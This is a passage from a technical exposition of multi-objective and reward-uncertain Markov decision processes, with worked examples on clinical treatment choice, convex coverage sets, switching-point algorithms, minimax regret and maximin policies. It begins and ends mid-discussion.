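A convex set does not capture preferences that change over time, even if it contains the reward functions from before and after the change, because each user in the family keeps one reward function throughout. A patient who has gained weight, for example, may care about it more than before. Suppose the first treatment determines the later options: one drug leads to the return vector of A, and the other leaves both B and D available. Suppose also that the patient judges the whole result at the end. A patient with w = 0.4 prefers A to B by 0.56 to 0.54, so a policy computed for a fixed w chooses the drug that leads to A. If w then rises to 0.9, the patient values A at only 0.26, while D would have been worth 0.65. Keeping B and D available would have given the patient 0.02 less if w had stayed at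 0.4, but 0.39 more if it rose to 0.9.

Lizotte and Laber's method recommends a set of treatments at each stage and lets the doctor and patient choose again every time. At the last stage, it keeps every treatment that is Pareto optimal. At earlier stages, a treatment's value depends on later choices, so the algorithm tracks many possible future policies. One version keeps a treatment if it is Pareto optimal under at least one of these policies. A stricter version requires it to be Pareto optimal under all of them, which protects patients who change their minds.

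They tested the method on data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs with 1,460 schizophrenia patients and, in this analysis, five initial treatments. The rewards were symptoms and body mass index (BMI), both as percentiles. The earlier method, with fixed linear preferences, recommended an average of 2.26 treatments per patient state, while the generous version of the new method recommended 4.14. In much of the data, the earlier method recommended only olanzapine, which was better for symptoms, and ziprasidone, which was better for weight.

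This shows that the weighted-sum model removes many options, but not that patients would do better with the longer list. A doctor who gets back four of the five drugs has learned little about which one to choose. The comparison also changes both assumptions at once, so it does not show how much each one matters. Lizotte and Laber argue that if two criteria are both acceptable, the designer should use the one that leaves more choice, but they do not claim that one list is better in general.

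The new method also requires a lot of computation. In one part of the trial's second phase, more than 10¹²⁴ policies were consistent with the recommended treatments. Lizotte and Laber reduced these to 1,213 by keeping only policies that a linear model could represent. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of stages.

### The units of the objectives

A weight has no meaning without units. Lizotte and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate. At w = 0.5, one unit of the first objective is worth one unit of the second. At w = 0.75, a patient needs three units of the first to compensate for losing one unit of the second. A patient who says both objectives are "equally important" has not specified an exchange rate.

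Suppose the designer rescales the first objective in the four-policy example so that its values double. The treatments stay the same, but the return vectors become (1.6, 0.2) for A, (1.0, 0.6) for B and (0.4, 0.7) for D.

| | Original units | First objective doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A is best | w below 0.43 | w below 0.60 |
| B is best | 0.43 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| D is best | w above 0.75 | w above 0.86 |
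| Regret of A at w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regret of B at w = 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Regret of B at w = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A patient who enters w = 0.5 now gets A instead of B. The designer can correct this by converting each weight w in the old units to 2w/(1 + w) in the new ones, so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and the recommendation is B again. A restricted range needs the same correction, which changes a range of 0.2 to 0.6 into one of 0.33 to 0.75.

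Lizotte and colleagues show that a poor choice of units can distort the results. When they multiplied the BMI reward by 50, the same three drugs remained optimal for some patients, in the same order, but two of them were optimal only for weights very close to 0. A designer who tried a grid of weights could have missed one of these two. Their exact method finds all three, but the resulting chart would still be of little use to a doctor.

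Converting the weights does not solve the problem for regret. In the new units, the loss that B causes to a patient with w = 0 doubles, while the loss to a patient with w = 1 stays the same. Among the four policies, the one with the smallest maximum regret changes from B to A. The designer is comparing one person's loss with another's, and neither person's preferences determine the exchange rate. Requiring the weights to sum to one sets this rate, but only by convention.

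One possible remedy is to measure each patient's regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies for that patient, so that doubling the units has no effect. But this measure is no longer convex, so the designer can no longer find the largest regret by checking only the extreme points. The regret of C as a share is 0.83 at w = 0 and 0.6 at w = 1, but it is 1 at w = 0.5, because C is the worst of the four policies for that patient.

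Another remedy is to use units with a common meaning, as Lizotte and colleagues do when they convert both rewards to percentiles. This makes the exchange rate easier to explain, but the rate then depends on the reference group. Most people are near the middle of the distribution, so a few kilograms can move a patient by many percentiles there and by very few at the extremes. Choosing the units is therefore part of judging whose losses count for how much, and a designer who promises a limit on regret should state the units.

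### An objective that nobody measured

All of this assumes that the list of objectives is complete. Suppose a patient also cares about staying alert, which nobody measured, and policies A, B, C and D score 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 on it. To a patient who gives equal weight to all three objectives, A and B are worth 0.43, C is worth 0.53 and D is worth 0.40. C is the best policy for this patient, but the designer has already discarded it because B is better on both recorded objectives and therefore beats C for every value of w. The worst-case guarantee does not cover this patient, because their reward function is outside R.

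The possible loss depends on how much the missing objective changes the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the visitation frequencies of any policy sum to 10, so a missing objective that changes each reward by at most 0.1 changes the value of any policy by at most 1. The policy that seemed best may be overvalued by 1 and the truly best one undervalued by 1, so the patient can lose up to 2.

The harm can be small when the missing objective is closely related to one on the list. Lizotte and colleagues added quality of life to an analysis of symptoms and weight gain. For patients with average symptoms who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, once the weight on weight gain was fixed, the recommended drug usually did not depend on how the patient divided the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life. They suggest this is because symptom control and quality of life are strongly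 associated. An analysis without quality of life would have given most of these patients the same advice. We can't assume the same for an objective like cost, which may have little to do with either.

Designers can also avoid discarding treatments over tiny differences. In Lizotte and Laber's example, a fourth treatment has expected rewards of (4.6, 4.6), slightly worse than the moderate one on both objectives. A doctor may still prefer it because it is cheaper or because the patient is allergic to the moderate one. Lizotte and Laber propose that one treatment should eliminate another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better by more than a set threshold on at least one. In the CATIE data, with a threshold of 2.5 percentiles and a further step that removed bad trade-offs, the average number of recommended treatments rose from 4.14 to 4.30. The rule would not keep C in the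 example above unless the threshold were at least 0.2.

A more radical solution is to give every state its own basis reward, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. As Mertens and colleagues point out, a weighted sum of these can represent any reward that depends only on the state, if the weights can be any numbers. The designer no longer needs a list of objectives, but a set that allows nearly all rewards gives very weak worst-case guarantees. This solution also does not help if the state omits something the patient cares about. If two patients have the same recorded symptoms and weight but one can barely stay awake, every reward function on those states gives both the same reward.

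## The best policy for every possible user

If weighted sums describe the users well enough and the list of objectives is reasonably complete, the designer can compute the best policy for every user in advance. There are infinitely many choices of weights, but a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for each choice. The designer has to find the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, and the weights for which each is best.

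### Value as a function of the weight

For a fixed policy, value is a straight line in w, which starts at the first return when w = 0 and ends at the second when w = 1. The four policies in the running example give these lines:

- A: 0.8 − 0.6w
- B: 0.5 + 0.1w
- C: 0.3 + 0.1w
- D: 0.2 + 0.5w

The optimal value V*(w) is the height of the highest line at w, so V* is piecewise linear (made of straight pieces). It is also convex, meaning that its slope never falls as w increases, because one line can rise above another only if it is steeper.

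A is best from w = 0 until it meets B, where 0.8 − 0.6w = 0.5 + 0.1w, at w = 3/7 or about 0.43. B is then best until it meets D at w = 0.75, and D is best beyond that. C is never best because it runs parallel to B and 0.2 below it. A and D also cross, at about 0.55, but B is above both there. The only switching points, the weights at which the best policy changes, are therefore 0.43 and 0.75.

The return on the second objective rises from 0.2 under A to 0.6 under B and 0.7 under D. More generally, a user who gives an objective more weight never gets a lower return on it from their optimal policy.

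Lizotte and colleagues store V* as a list of the switching points and the two ends of the range. In the example, the list contains the points 0, 0.43, 0.75 and 1, their values (0.80, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.70), and the policies that are best at each point. For a user with w = 0.6, the computer looks up the neighbouring points, 0.43 and 0.75. B is optimal at both, so it is optimal between them. Binary search can find the neighbouring points in a list of 1,000 with about ten comparisons.

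### The same answer as a convex hull

We can also plot each policy as a point, with its first return on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. For a given w, all points with the same weighted value lie on a straight line. If we slide this line up and to the right, the last point it touches is the best policy. At w = 0.5, that point is B.

The policies that are best for some w are the corners of the upper-right convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if stretched around the points on that side. Here it runs from A to B to D, and C lies inside. Each corner is best for a range of weights, and each edge corresponds to the weight at which the best policy changes. From A to B, symptom relief falls by 0.3 and avoided weight gain rises by 0.4. A user is indifferent between the two when 0.3(1 − w) = 0.4w, which again gives w = 3/7.

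This is useful because standard programs can find the hull of n points in two or three dimensions in time proportional to n log n. The method also works for a restricted range of weights. If every patient has a w between 0.2 and 0.6, the designer plots each policy's values at those two weights instead. B's point is then (0.52, 0.56) and D's is (0.30, 0.50). D is worse than B at both weights, so the designer can drop it along with C.

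### Working backwards through the stages

A problem with several stages has too many policies for the designer to list them all and draw one hull. Lizotte and colleagues work backwards from the last stage, as in ordinary dynamic programming, but they carry a function of w instead of a single number.

Suppose a patient starts on drug X. After the first stage the patient is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and only the final outcome counts. In state 1 the options are A, B, C and D. In state 2 they are E, with the return vector (0.7, 0.3), and F, with (0.4, 0.5). The algorithm first maximises over the actions in each state by taking a convex hull. State 1 has switching points at 0.43 and 0.75, and state 2 has one at 0.60.

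The algorithm next takes the expectation over the two states. Between neighbouring switching points, both value functions are straight lines, so their average is too. It therefore merges the two lists of switching points into 0.43, 0.60 and 0.75 and computes the average at each of these points and at the ends. This gives the value of starting with X for every w.

It then maximises over the first drugs. Suppose the alternative, drug Y, always leads to the return vector (0.55, 0.5). Within each interval between merged switching points, both drugs have straight lines, so the algorithm can use a hull again. If the same drug is best at both ends of an interval, it is best throughout and no hull is necessary. The result is:

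| Weight w | First drug | Then in state 1 | Then in state 2 | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.43 | X | A | E | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.43 to 0.50 | X | B | E | (0.60, 0.45) |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | Y | – | – | (0.55, 0.50) |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | X | B | F | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 0.75 to 1 | X | D | F | (0.30, 0.60) |

X is best in two separate ranges of w, because it leaves the later choice open and suits patients with strong priorities of either kind. An action can be best in only one unbroken range at the last stage, but a doctor can't assume this at earlier stages. A designer who checked only w = 0 and w = 1 would miss Y.

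### Merging lists and adding points

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) presents an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. It stores the corners of a convex hull for each state and action. To update them, it pools the corners for all actions in each next state and keeps only the corners of the pooled set's hull. It then averages these hulls over the next states, discounts the result, and adds the immediate reward vector. The algorithm repeats this until the hulls stop changing. For any weight vector w, choosing the best corner under w reduces each update to a step of ordinary value iteration. Barrett and Narayanan use this fact to prove that the algorithm finds the optimal policy for every w.

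The two methods differ in how they take the expectation. Barrett and Narayanan describe adding every corner of one hull to every corner of the other, then discarding the sums that are not on the new hull. In the example, state 1 has three corners and state 2 has two, which gives six sums. Two of these, A with F and D with E, are discarded. A is best in state 1 only if w is at most 0.43, and F is best in state 2 only if w is at least 0.60, so no user wants both.

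Merging switching points never creates such combinations. If the two lists have k₁ and k₂ points, merging takes about k₁ + k₂ evaluations, while adding all pairs creates about k₁ × k₂ sums. With 100 useful actions in each of two states, that means roughly 200 evaluations instead of 10,000 sums. However, adding all pairs is the simplest version of the older method. Barrett and Narayanan call it naive and mention that efficient alternatives exist for two or three objectives. With two, one can merge the edges of the hulls in order of slope, which amounts to merging the switching points.

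### How many switching points there can be

Efficient merging doesn't help if the lists become very long. With 5 actions, a state at the last stage has at most 4 switching points. With 10 states, the value of each action one stage earlier can have up to 40, because each of the 10 next states can contribute 4. These divide the range into 41 intervals, and maximising over the actions can add 4 more in each, for a total of 204. The limit one stage before that is 10,204.

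Lizotte and colleagues give a general bound for problems with |S| states and |A| actions. At k stages before the last, it is proportional to |S|ᵏ|A|ᵏ⁺¹, so each extra stage multiplies it by |S| times |A|. In problems with no fixed end, the limit is the number of deterministic policies, and Barrett and Narayanan note that in the worst case all of them could be optimal for some weight. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are nearly 10 million deterministic policies.

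Real problems can be much simpler. Barrett and Narayanan tested their algorithm on a small game in which an agent collects two resources and may lose them to enemies on the way home. With three objectives and non-negative weights, only six policies were optimal. Lizotte and colleagues found that the value function for their clinical data had many pieces, but the recommended treatment was mostly the same in neighbouring pieces. Many switching points change only later decisions, as at w = 0.43 in the table, where the first drug stays the same.

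With three objectives, the weights form a triangle and the pieces are polygons inside it. Intersecting every polygon from one state with every polygon from another would be very slow, and most intersections are empty. Lizotte and colleagues instead use a standard method for dividing a plane into triangles, which keeps the growth rate the same as for two objectives. Because rounding errors can still create false corners where several lines should meet at one point, the researchers use a geometry library designed to prevent this. They leave an efficient method for more than three objectives to future work.

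### When values come from regression

The recursion so far assumes a finite list of states. Clinical records contain continuous measurements, such as symptom severity, and few patients have identical measurements. Lizotte and colleagues therefore use fitted-Q iteration, which also works backwards through the stages but uses a regression at each stage to predict value from the patient's measurements.

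This changes the shape of the value function. In a finite problem, the expectation weights each next state by its probability, which is never negative, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. A regression prediction is also a weighted sum of the values in the data, but some of its weights can be negative. Suppose three patients have severity scores of 0, 1 and 2 and estimated later values of y₀, y₁ and y₂. The best-fitting straight line predicts, for a patient with a score of 0,

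(5/6)y₀ + (1/3)y₁ − (1/6)y₂

If y₀ and y₁ are 0.6 for every w, and y₂ is the larger of w and 1 − w, the prediction is about 0.53 at w = 0 and w = 1 but 0.62 at w = 0.5. The true optimal value is convex and can't have such a peak, so the peak must be an error caused by the straight-line model.

Convex hull value iteration cannot represent such a function, because the highest of several lines is always convex. The list of switching points still works, because regression predictions are linear in the values they are based on and so remain straight lines in w between neighbouring switching points. The algorithm collects the switching points from all patient records, runs one regression at each, and interpolates. This gives the same result as running a separate analysis for every possible w. The amount of computation now depends on the number of records instead of the number of states. With 1,000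 records and 5 treatments, there can be 4,000 switching points one stage before the last.

The method is exact only for the fitted model. Lizotte and colleagues do not calculate how uncertain the switching points are, and a switching point at 0.43 could have been elsewhere if the trial had enrolled different patients.

A designer may also want to know whether any patient should ever get a particular drug, for example to help a hospital decide what to stock. C is never best in one state but could be best in another. With one measurement and two objectives, we can draw a map with severity on one axis and w on the other, and mark where each drug is best at the last stage. Lizotte and colleagues prove that checking the edges of the map and the points where three drugs tie is enough. A drug missing from all of these could only be best in an area surrounded by one other drug's area, and the shape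 of the boundaries rules this out. For more measurements or objectives, their method depends on a conjecture.

### Searching for nondominated policies

Switching points have a natural order when there is only one weight, but not when the reward set is a polytope in many dimensions, such as a box with an interval for each reward. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, developed a search called πWitness for this case. It finds the nondominated policies, which they wanted in order to speed up regret calculations, but it can be used for any purpose.

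The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with one that is optimal for an arbitrary reward function in R. For each policy on the list, it considers small adjustments that take some action a if the process starts in state s and follow the original policy afterwards. It then uses a linear program to search for a reward function in R, called a witness, for which the adjusted policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it solves the ordinary MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy to the list. It stops when no adjustment has a witness.

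Suppose the search has found A and D, and an adjusted policy has the return vector (0.5, 0.5). Its lead over both is largest at w = 6/11, where it is worth 0.50 and each of them is worth 0.47. Solving the problem for that weight gives B, worth 0.55. The adjusted policy is not optimal for any weight, but it showed that the list was incomplete.

The search won't stop before the list is complete, provided the algorithm compares each new action with the policy's value from the same state. If the list is incomplete, there is a reward function for which even the best policy on the list is not optimal. By a standard result about MDPs, changing that policy's action in some state improves it, and the changed policy then beats every policy on the list for that reward function. The published formula effectively compares the new action with the policy's average value over all starting states, so it could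 miss an improvement in a state with low value. Da Silva and Costa give a corrected formula in *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies, so it matters how many there are. In random problems where the reward depended on two yes-or-no features, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 3.5 nondominated policies with 4 states and 11 with 64 states. The number of unknown reward parameters had a much larger effect than the number of states. The table shows averages over 20 random problems with 64 states.

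| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The results varied widely, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages in the last two rows. When every state and action had its own interval, some problems with at most 7 states had more than 1,000 nondominated policies. A short list of basis rewards therefore makes the computation much easier than a box does, even if the problem has many states.

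### Stopping early with a known error

Most of these policies may be only slightly better than others on the list. Regan and Boutilier reordered the search to first explore adjustments to the policies that had brought the largest improvements. In problems with 6 reward parameters, they used the partial list to calculate minimax regret and compared the result with the exact answer. The error fell below 2% after 300 policies in problems with 128 states and after 500 in problems with 256 states. In a new problem, however, the designer would not know the exact answer, so they could not tell when to stop.

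Their later paper on online optimisation solves this with an algorithm that has an error bound at every step. It divides the reward set into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within a region, the list's shortfall is that policy's regret, which is largest at a corner of the region for the reason given earlier. The algorithm solves the ordinary MDP at every corner and adds the optimal policy from the corner with the largest shortfall to the list.

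With A and D on the list, the corners are w = 0, 6/11 and 1. The shortfall is 0 at both ends and 0.08 at 6/11, where the algorithm finds B. Adding B creates new corners at 3/7 and 3/4, and solving the problem there finds nothing better. Solving five ordinary planning problems is therefore enough to prove that A, B or D is optimal for every user, however many other policies exist. If the designer stops earlier, the largest shortfall is the most any user can lose by choosing from the list. The proof requires the optimal value to be convex, so it does not apply to the regression estimates above.

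da Silva and Costa reach the same query by geometry. Their algorithm builds a polytope from known return vectors and takes the direction perpendicular to each face as the next set of weights. For the line between A and D, this direction again gives w = 6/11. If the optimal policy for those weights lies beyond the face, the polytope grows. If not, the face is part of the true boundary.

In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems with 128 states, the largest shortfall fell to well under 1% of its initial level after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The initial level is the shortfall with an empty list, so even one reasonable policy would remove much of the error. A more realistic test used a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, with 12 reward parameters. To keep each regret calculation to a second or less, the designers could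 keep less than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list of this size, the guaranteed limit on regret did not fall below about 18% of its initial level, however many questions the user answered. It fell to zero only when the program replaced policies on the list as the answers came in.

The number of corners also grows quickly with the number of reward parameters. The new algorithm was faster than πWitness on these small problems, but its advantage shrank when the number of parameters rose from 6 to 8.

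### Coverage sets and the Pareto front

For linear weights, researchers call the smallest useful list a convex coverage set. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) defines it as the part of the Pareto front that is sufficient for linear preferences. The set can also leave out some nondominated policies. Suppose a fifth policy has the return vector (0.65, 0.4), halfway between A and B. It is optimal only at w = 3/7, where A and B are optimal too, so no user needs it. *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu, 2018) also distinguishes all the policies on the hull from a coverage set, which needs only one for each weight.

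The Pareto front can be much larger. In an example from Barrett and Narayanan, a guinea pig can run to one of four places in a maze, with different amounts of hay and carrot:

| Place | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

All four places are Pareto optimal, but the convex coverage set contains only the first three. Place 4, like the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, is not best for any weights. An animal that gives hay a weight above 0.6 should go to place 1, one with a weight below 0.4 should go to place 2, and the rest should go to place 3.

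Randomising between policies changes the Pareto front but not the convex coverage set. If the animal goes to place 1 a quarter of the time and to place 3 otherwise, it gets 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot on average, which beats place 4. Place 4 is then no longer Pareto optimal, but every mixture of places 1 and 3, or of places 3 and 2, is. The front becomes two line segments, and mixing the same three policies produces every point on them. So a designer who may randomise, and whose users care about averages, can reach the whole front using only the policies in the convex coverage set.

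If the designer can't randomise, the problem is also harder to compute. Suppose a hospital wants a policy that scores at least 0.5 on symptom relief and 0.5 on avoided weight gain. With randomisation, a linear program over the visitation frequencies can be used to check whether such a policy exists. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that this question is NP-complete for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, even with two objectives. Their mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no choices, can still solve some problems in practice.

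### Current methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Exact lists are infeasible when the state is an image or the position of a robot's joints, so current methods approximate the coverage set with neural networks. Some still use linear weights, but without a written reward function. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from a teacher who compares short segments of behaviour. It proves that the optimal policies for all weights make up the entire convex Pareto front if the teacher always reports the true preference. For a non-convex front, it adds a separate procedure where the teacher compares pairs of policies.

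Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, train one network that takes the preferences as an input. They point out that linear weights are a poor input for covering the whole front. The return vector jumps at each switching point, and policies such as A and B tie there, so the network has no single target to learn.

Their alternative is a smooth version of the Chebyshev method described earlier. For a preference vector ω and a policy with returns vₖ, the utility is

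−τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − vₖ)/τ)

where Iₖ is at least as high as the best possible return on objective k. The constant τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the utility approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall from I.

If I = (0.8, 0.7), with no smoothing and randomisation allowed, the best choice under equal preferences is to use A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise, because the shortfall is then about 0.21 on both objectives. If the preference for the second objective rises to 0.6, A's share falls to 1/6. The returns change gradually, whereas linear weights would produce a jump. These preferences are not exchange rates, so a preference of 0.5 does not mean the same as w = 0.5.

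Kubo and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, each strictly positive preference vector has exactly one best return vector, which is Pareto optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal return vector is best for some such preference vector. The best returns also change continuously with the preferences, as long as no preference gets too close to zero. Their algorithm finds the policy in rounds. Each round replaces the utility with a linear function that has the same slope at the current returns, then solves the resulting one-reward problem with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. After k rounds, the remaining gap in utility is at most proportional to 1/k.

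The neural-network version has no such guarantee. On eight tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-objective test problems, it had the best average rank among recent methods on hypervolume, the same kind of covered-area score as in the Deep Sea Treasure test. The average rank does not measure how large the differences were. Hypervolume can also rise without benefiting users with linear weights. Measured from (0, 0), policies A, B and D cover an area of 0.38, and adding all their mixtures raises it by about 20%, to 0.455. No user in the convex reward set gains from the mixtures, because A, B or D was already the best policy for each of them.

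## One policy judged by its worst-case value

A coverage set is useful only if someone can choose from it. When every user must get the same policy, a cautious way to score it is by its worst-case value, the lowest value it gives to any user in R. The maximin policy makes this score as high as possible:

max over f of (min over r in R of r · f)

where f ranges over the possible tables of visitation frequencies. In the four-policy example, with every w from 0 to 1 allowed, the designer only has to check w = 0 and w = 1. The worst-case values are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D, so B is the best choice without randomisation. Using A with probability 1/7 and B otherwise raises the worst case to 0.543. The patient who wanted balance preferred the same mixture, because a policy's lowest value over all weights is the smaller of its two returns.

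### A game between the planner and an adversary

The formula describes a zero-sum game between the planner, who picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary, who knows the policy and picks the user. The adversary picks w = 1 against A and w = 0 against B, but the mixture gives 0.543 for every w. Randomising helps because A and B do badly for opposite users, and the adversary has to choose before the draw between A and B.

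Suppose the adversary moves first and the planner responds with the best policy for that user. The adversary picks w = 3/7, where V*(w) reaches its minimum, which is also 0.543. Grand-Clément proves that the two orders give the same value whenever R is convex and compact. If R contained only the users w = 0 and w = 1, a planner who moved second would get at least 0.7, but one who moved first would still get only 0.543. The difference of 0.157 is the benefit of knowing which kind of user has arrived. It disappears when R also contains the users in between, because the adversary can then choose w = 3/7.

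The designer can't find the maximin policy just by solving the problem for this least favourable user. A and B tie at w = 3/7, so an ordinary planning algorithm may return either of them instead of the right mixture.

### The linear program

If R consists of the weighted averages of a few basis rewards, the designer can find the mixture with a linear program:

maximise t, subject to t ≤ rᵢ · f for every basis reward rᵢ

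with f restricted by the flow conditions given earlier. The variable t is a value that every user is sure to get. The designer then recovers the policy from the frequencies as before.

For a polytope with many corners, R = {r : Cr ≤ d}, the designer can avoid listing the corners by using a standard fact about linear programs. Take one non-negative number for each inequality, and call the list of these numbers y. If Cᵀy = −f, then

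r · f = −y · (Cr) ≥ −y · d

for every r in R, so −y · d is a lower bound on the policy's value. The best such bound equals the true minimum. The whole problem becomes

maximise −y · d, subject to Cᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0

again with the flow conditions on f. For a box of 50 rewards, this program has 50 frequencies and 100 additional variables, although the box has about 10¹⁵ corners. If R has curved sides, the same approach usually gives a convex program, which standard software can also solve.

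This also explains why the designer does not need the rectangularity assumption described earlier. Methods for uncertain transitions usually work backwards and compute a worst-case value for each state separately, which only works if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. The linear program covers the whole course of treatment at once, so constraints that link rewards in different states are added as rows of C.

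The drawback is that the best policy may depend on where users start. In an example from Grand-Clément, the process lasts for one step and a number t between 0 and 1 identifies the user. In state 1, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state 2, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. If everyone starts in state 2, the maximin policy takes the safe action. If half start in each state, the safe action leads to a worst-case average of 0, at t = 1. Choosing evenly between safe and risky gives every user 0.25 on average, because users with a high t get little in state 1 but gain most from the risky action in state 2. A clinic that adopts the policy for a different mix of patients may therefore have to solve the problem again.

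There may also be more than one maximin policy. Policies with return vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) have the same worst-case value, although the second is better for every user with w above 0. Grand-Clément shows that at least one maximin policy is always Pareto optimal. The designer can find one by solving a second program that keeps the worst-case value fixed and maximises the sum of the returns.

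### What the guarantee means for one patient

The value 0.543 is an expected value before the draw. A patient with w = 1 has a one in seven chance of getting A, which is worth 0.2 to them, and otherwise gets B, which is worth 0.6. If the adversary could pick the user after seeing the draw, the mixture would do worse than always using B, as it did for a patient who wants balance in a single course of treatment.

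Even before the draw, the mixture isn't better than B for everyone. B gives a patient with weight w a value of 0.5 + 0.1w. Patients with w below 3/7 gain up to 0.043 from the mixture, while those with a higher w lose up to 0.057. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mixture lowers the average value from 0.55 to 0.543. Grand-Clément notes that a randomised policy can also be hard to explain to practitioners, since it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. A hospital could reasonably accept B's lower guarantee and use it instead of the mixture.

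### Boxes and the charge of over-caution

When R is a box, the problem is much simpler. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so lowering a reward can never raise a policy's value. The worst reward function for every policy is therefore the one with every entry at its lower bound l:

min over r in R of r · f = l · f

The designer only has to solve an ordinary MDP with pessimistic rewards. Some deterministic policy is optimal, and the upper bounds make no difference.

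But the user with all these low rewards may not exist. Suppose A, B, C and D are four actions at a single decision, and each has an interval that covers its value for every w. A's reward then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and B's between 0.5 and 0.6. These intervals form a box that includes a user who gets 0.2 from A and 0.5 from B, although in the original set anyone who gets 0.2 from A gets 0.6 from B. With the box, mixing A and B no longer raises the worst-case value, so the best worst-case value falls from 0.543 to 0.5.

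The loss can be larger over several steps. The policy described earlier that earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1) gives every user a total of 1, but its worst-case value drops to 0 under a box that allows each step's reward to be anything from 0 to 1.

A box can even make the criterion useless. In the earlier example, x was the reward for a month of severe weight gain, y was the reward for a month of mild weight gain, and both lay between 0 and 1. The worst case is x = y = 0, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the criterion cannot rank them. Adding the expert's statement that y is at least 0.3 higher than x changes the worst case to x = 0, y = 0.3. A policy with eight months of mild weight gain and two of severe then has a worst-case value of 2.4, and one with three months of mild and seven of severe has 0.9.

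The over-caution in these examples comes from the shape of the set, and the designer can reduce it by including known relationships between rewards. Making the set smaller doesn't always help. Restricting w to between 0.2 and 0.6 doesn't change the maximin policy or its guarantee of 0.543, because the range still includes 3/7. If w is restricted to between 0.2 and 0.4, the maximin policy is A, with a guarantee of 0.56.

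### Rewards consistent with expert guidance

Designers can also get information about the shape of the set from experts' behaviour. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, assume that an expert's policy is within ε of the best possible value under the true reward. This relaxes the earlier condition for rewards consistent with a user's behaviour, and the set is still convex. If the expert's visitation frequencies are e, it contains every reward function with

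r · e ≥ r · g − ε for the frequencies g of every other policy

Rewards are weighted sums of state features, such as terrain type, with each weight between −1 and 1. Because each expert adds conditions on the same weights, the designer can combine experts who worked in different environments, as long as the features are the same.

The maximin policy maximizes worst-case value rather than imitating the expert. In one example, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one basis reward and 70 under the other, while an alternative route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's on every basis reward, keeps the expert's route. The maximin policy takes the alternative, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

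There are too many conditions to write down, so Huang and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which needs only a way to find a condition that a given point breaks. The method keeps an ellipsoid that must contain the answer and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a condition, the method cuts the ellipsoid there and draws a smaller one around the remaining part. To test a reward function, the algorithm solves the ordinary MDP for it. If the best policy beats the expert's by more than ε, the reward function is inconsistent with the expert, and the comparison with that policy is the broken condition. A planning algorithm can also test whether a combination of feature totals is achievable. The final policy is a random mixture of policies found along the way.

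The method finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, but it runs one ellipsoid search inside another and is slow in practice. Huang and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with a simpler method, follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards plus random noise, and the adversary finds the worst reward for the sum of past policies plus noise. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. With five features, the bound requires over 100,000 rounds to guarantee an error below 1 with 90% confidence.

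In the first experiment, the expert moved through a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The learned policy then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also had a fifth type. It avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A baseline policy that assigned the new terrain a random reward crossed it.

The second experiment used CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The researchers added a block on each side of the centre, and the consequences of passing either block were unknown. One expert had practised with only the left block and kept to the right. The policy learned from that expert's data alone stayed near the centre and avoided both blocks. A second expert had practised with only the right block and had moved over it. The policy learned from both experts' data went further to the right.

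In the grid experiment, the expert never encountered the fifth terrain, so nothing keeps its weight above the lower limit of −1, and the policy plans for that worst case. For that feature, using the set is as cautious as using a box. The policy would avoid the new terrain even if it were a harmless short cut, and the experiment did not measure how much reward such a detour would lose. The second expert in CartPole shows how one more demonstration can remove unnecessary caution.

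### Balls and regularised policies

For a ball around an estimated reward r̂, the worst case has a simple formula. The adversary subtracts most where the policy spends most time, which gives

min over r in R of r · f = r̂ · f − α‖f‖

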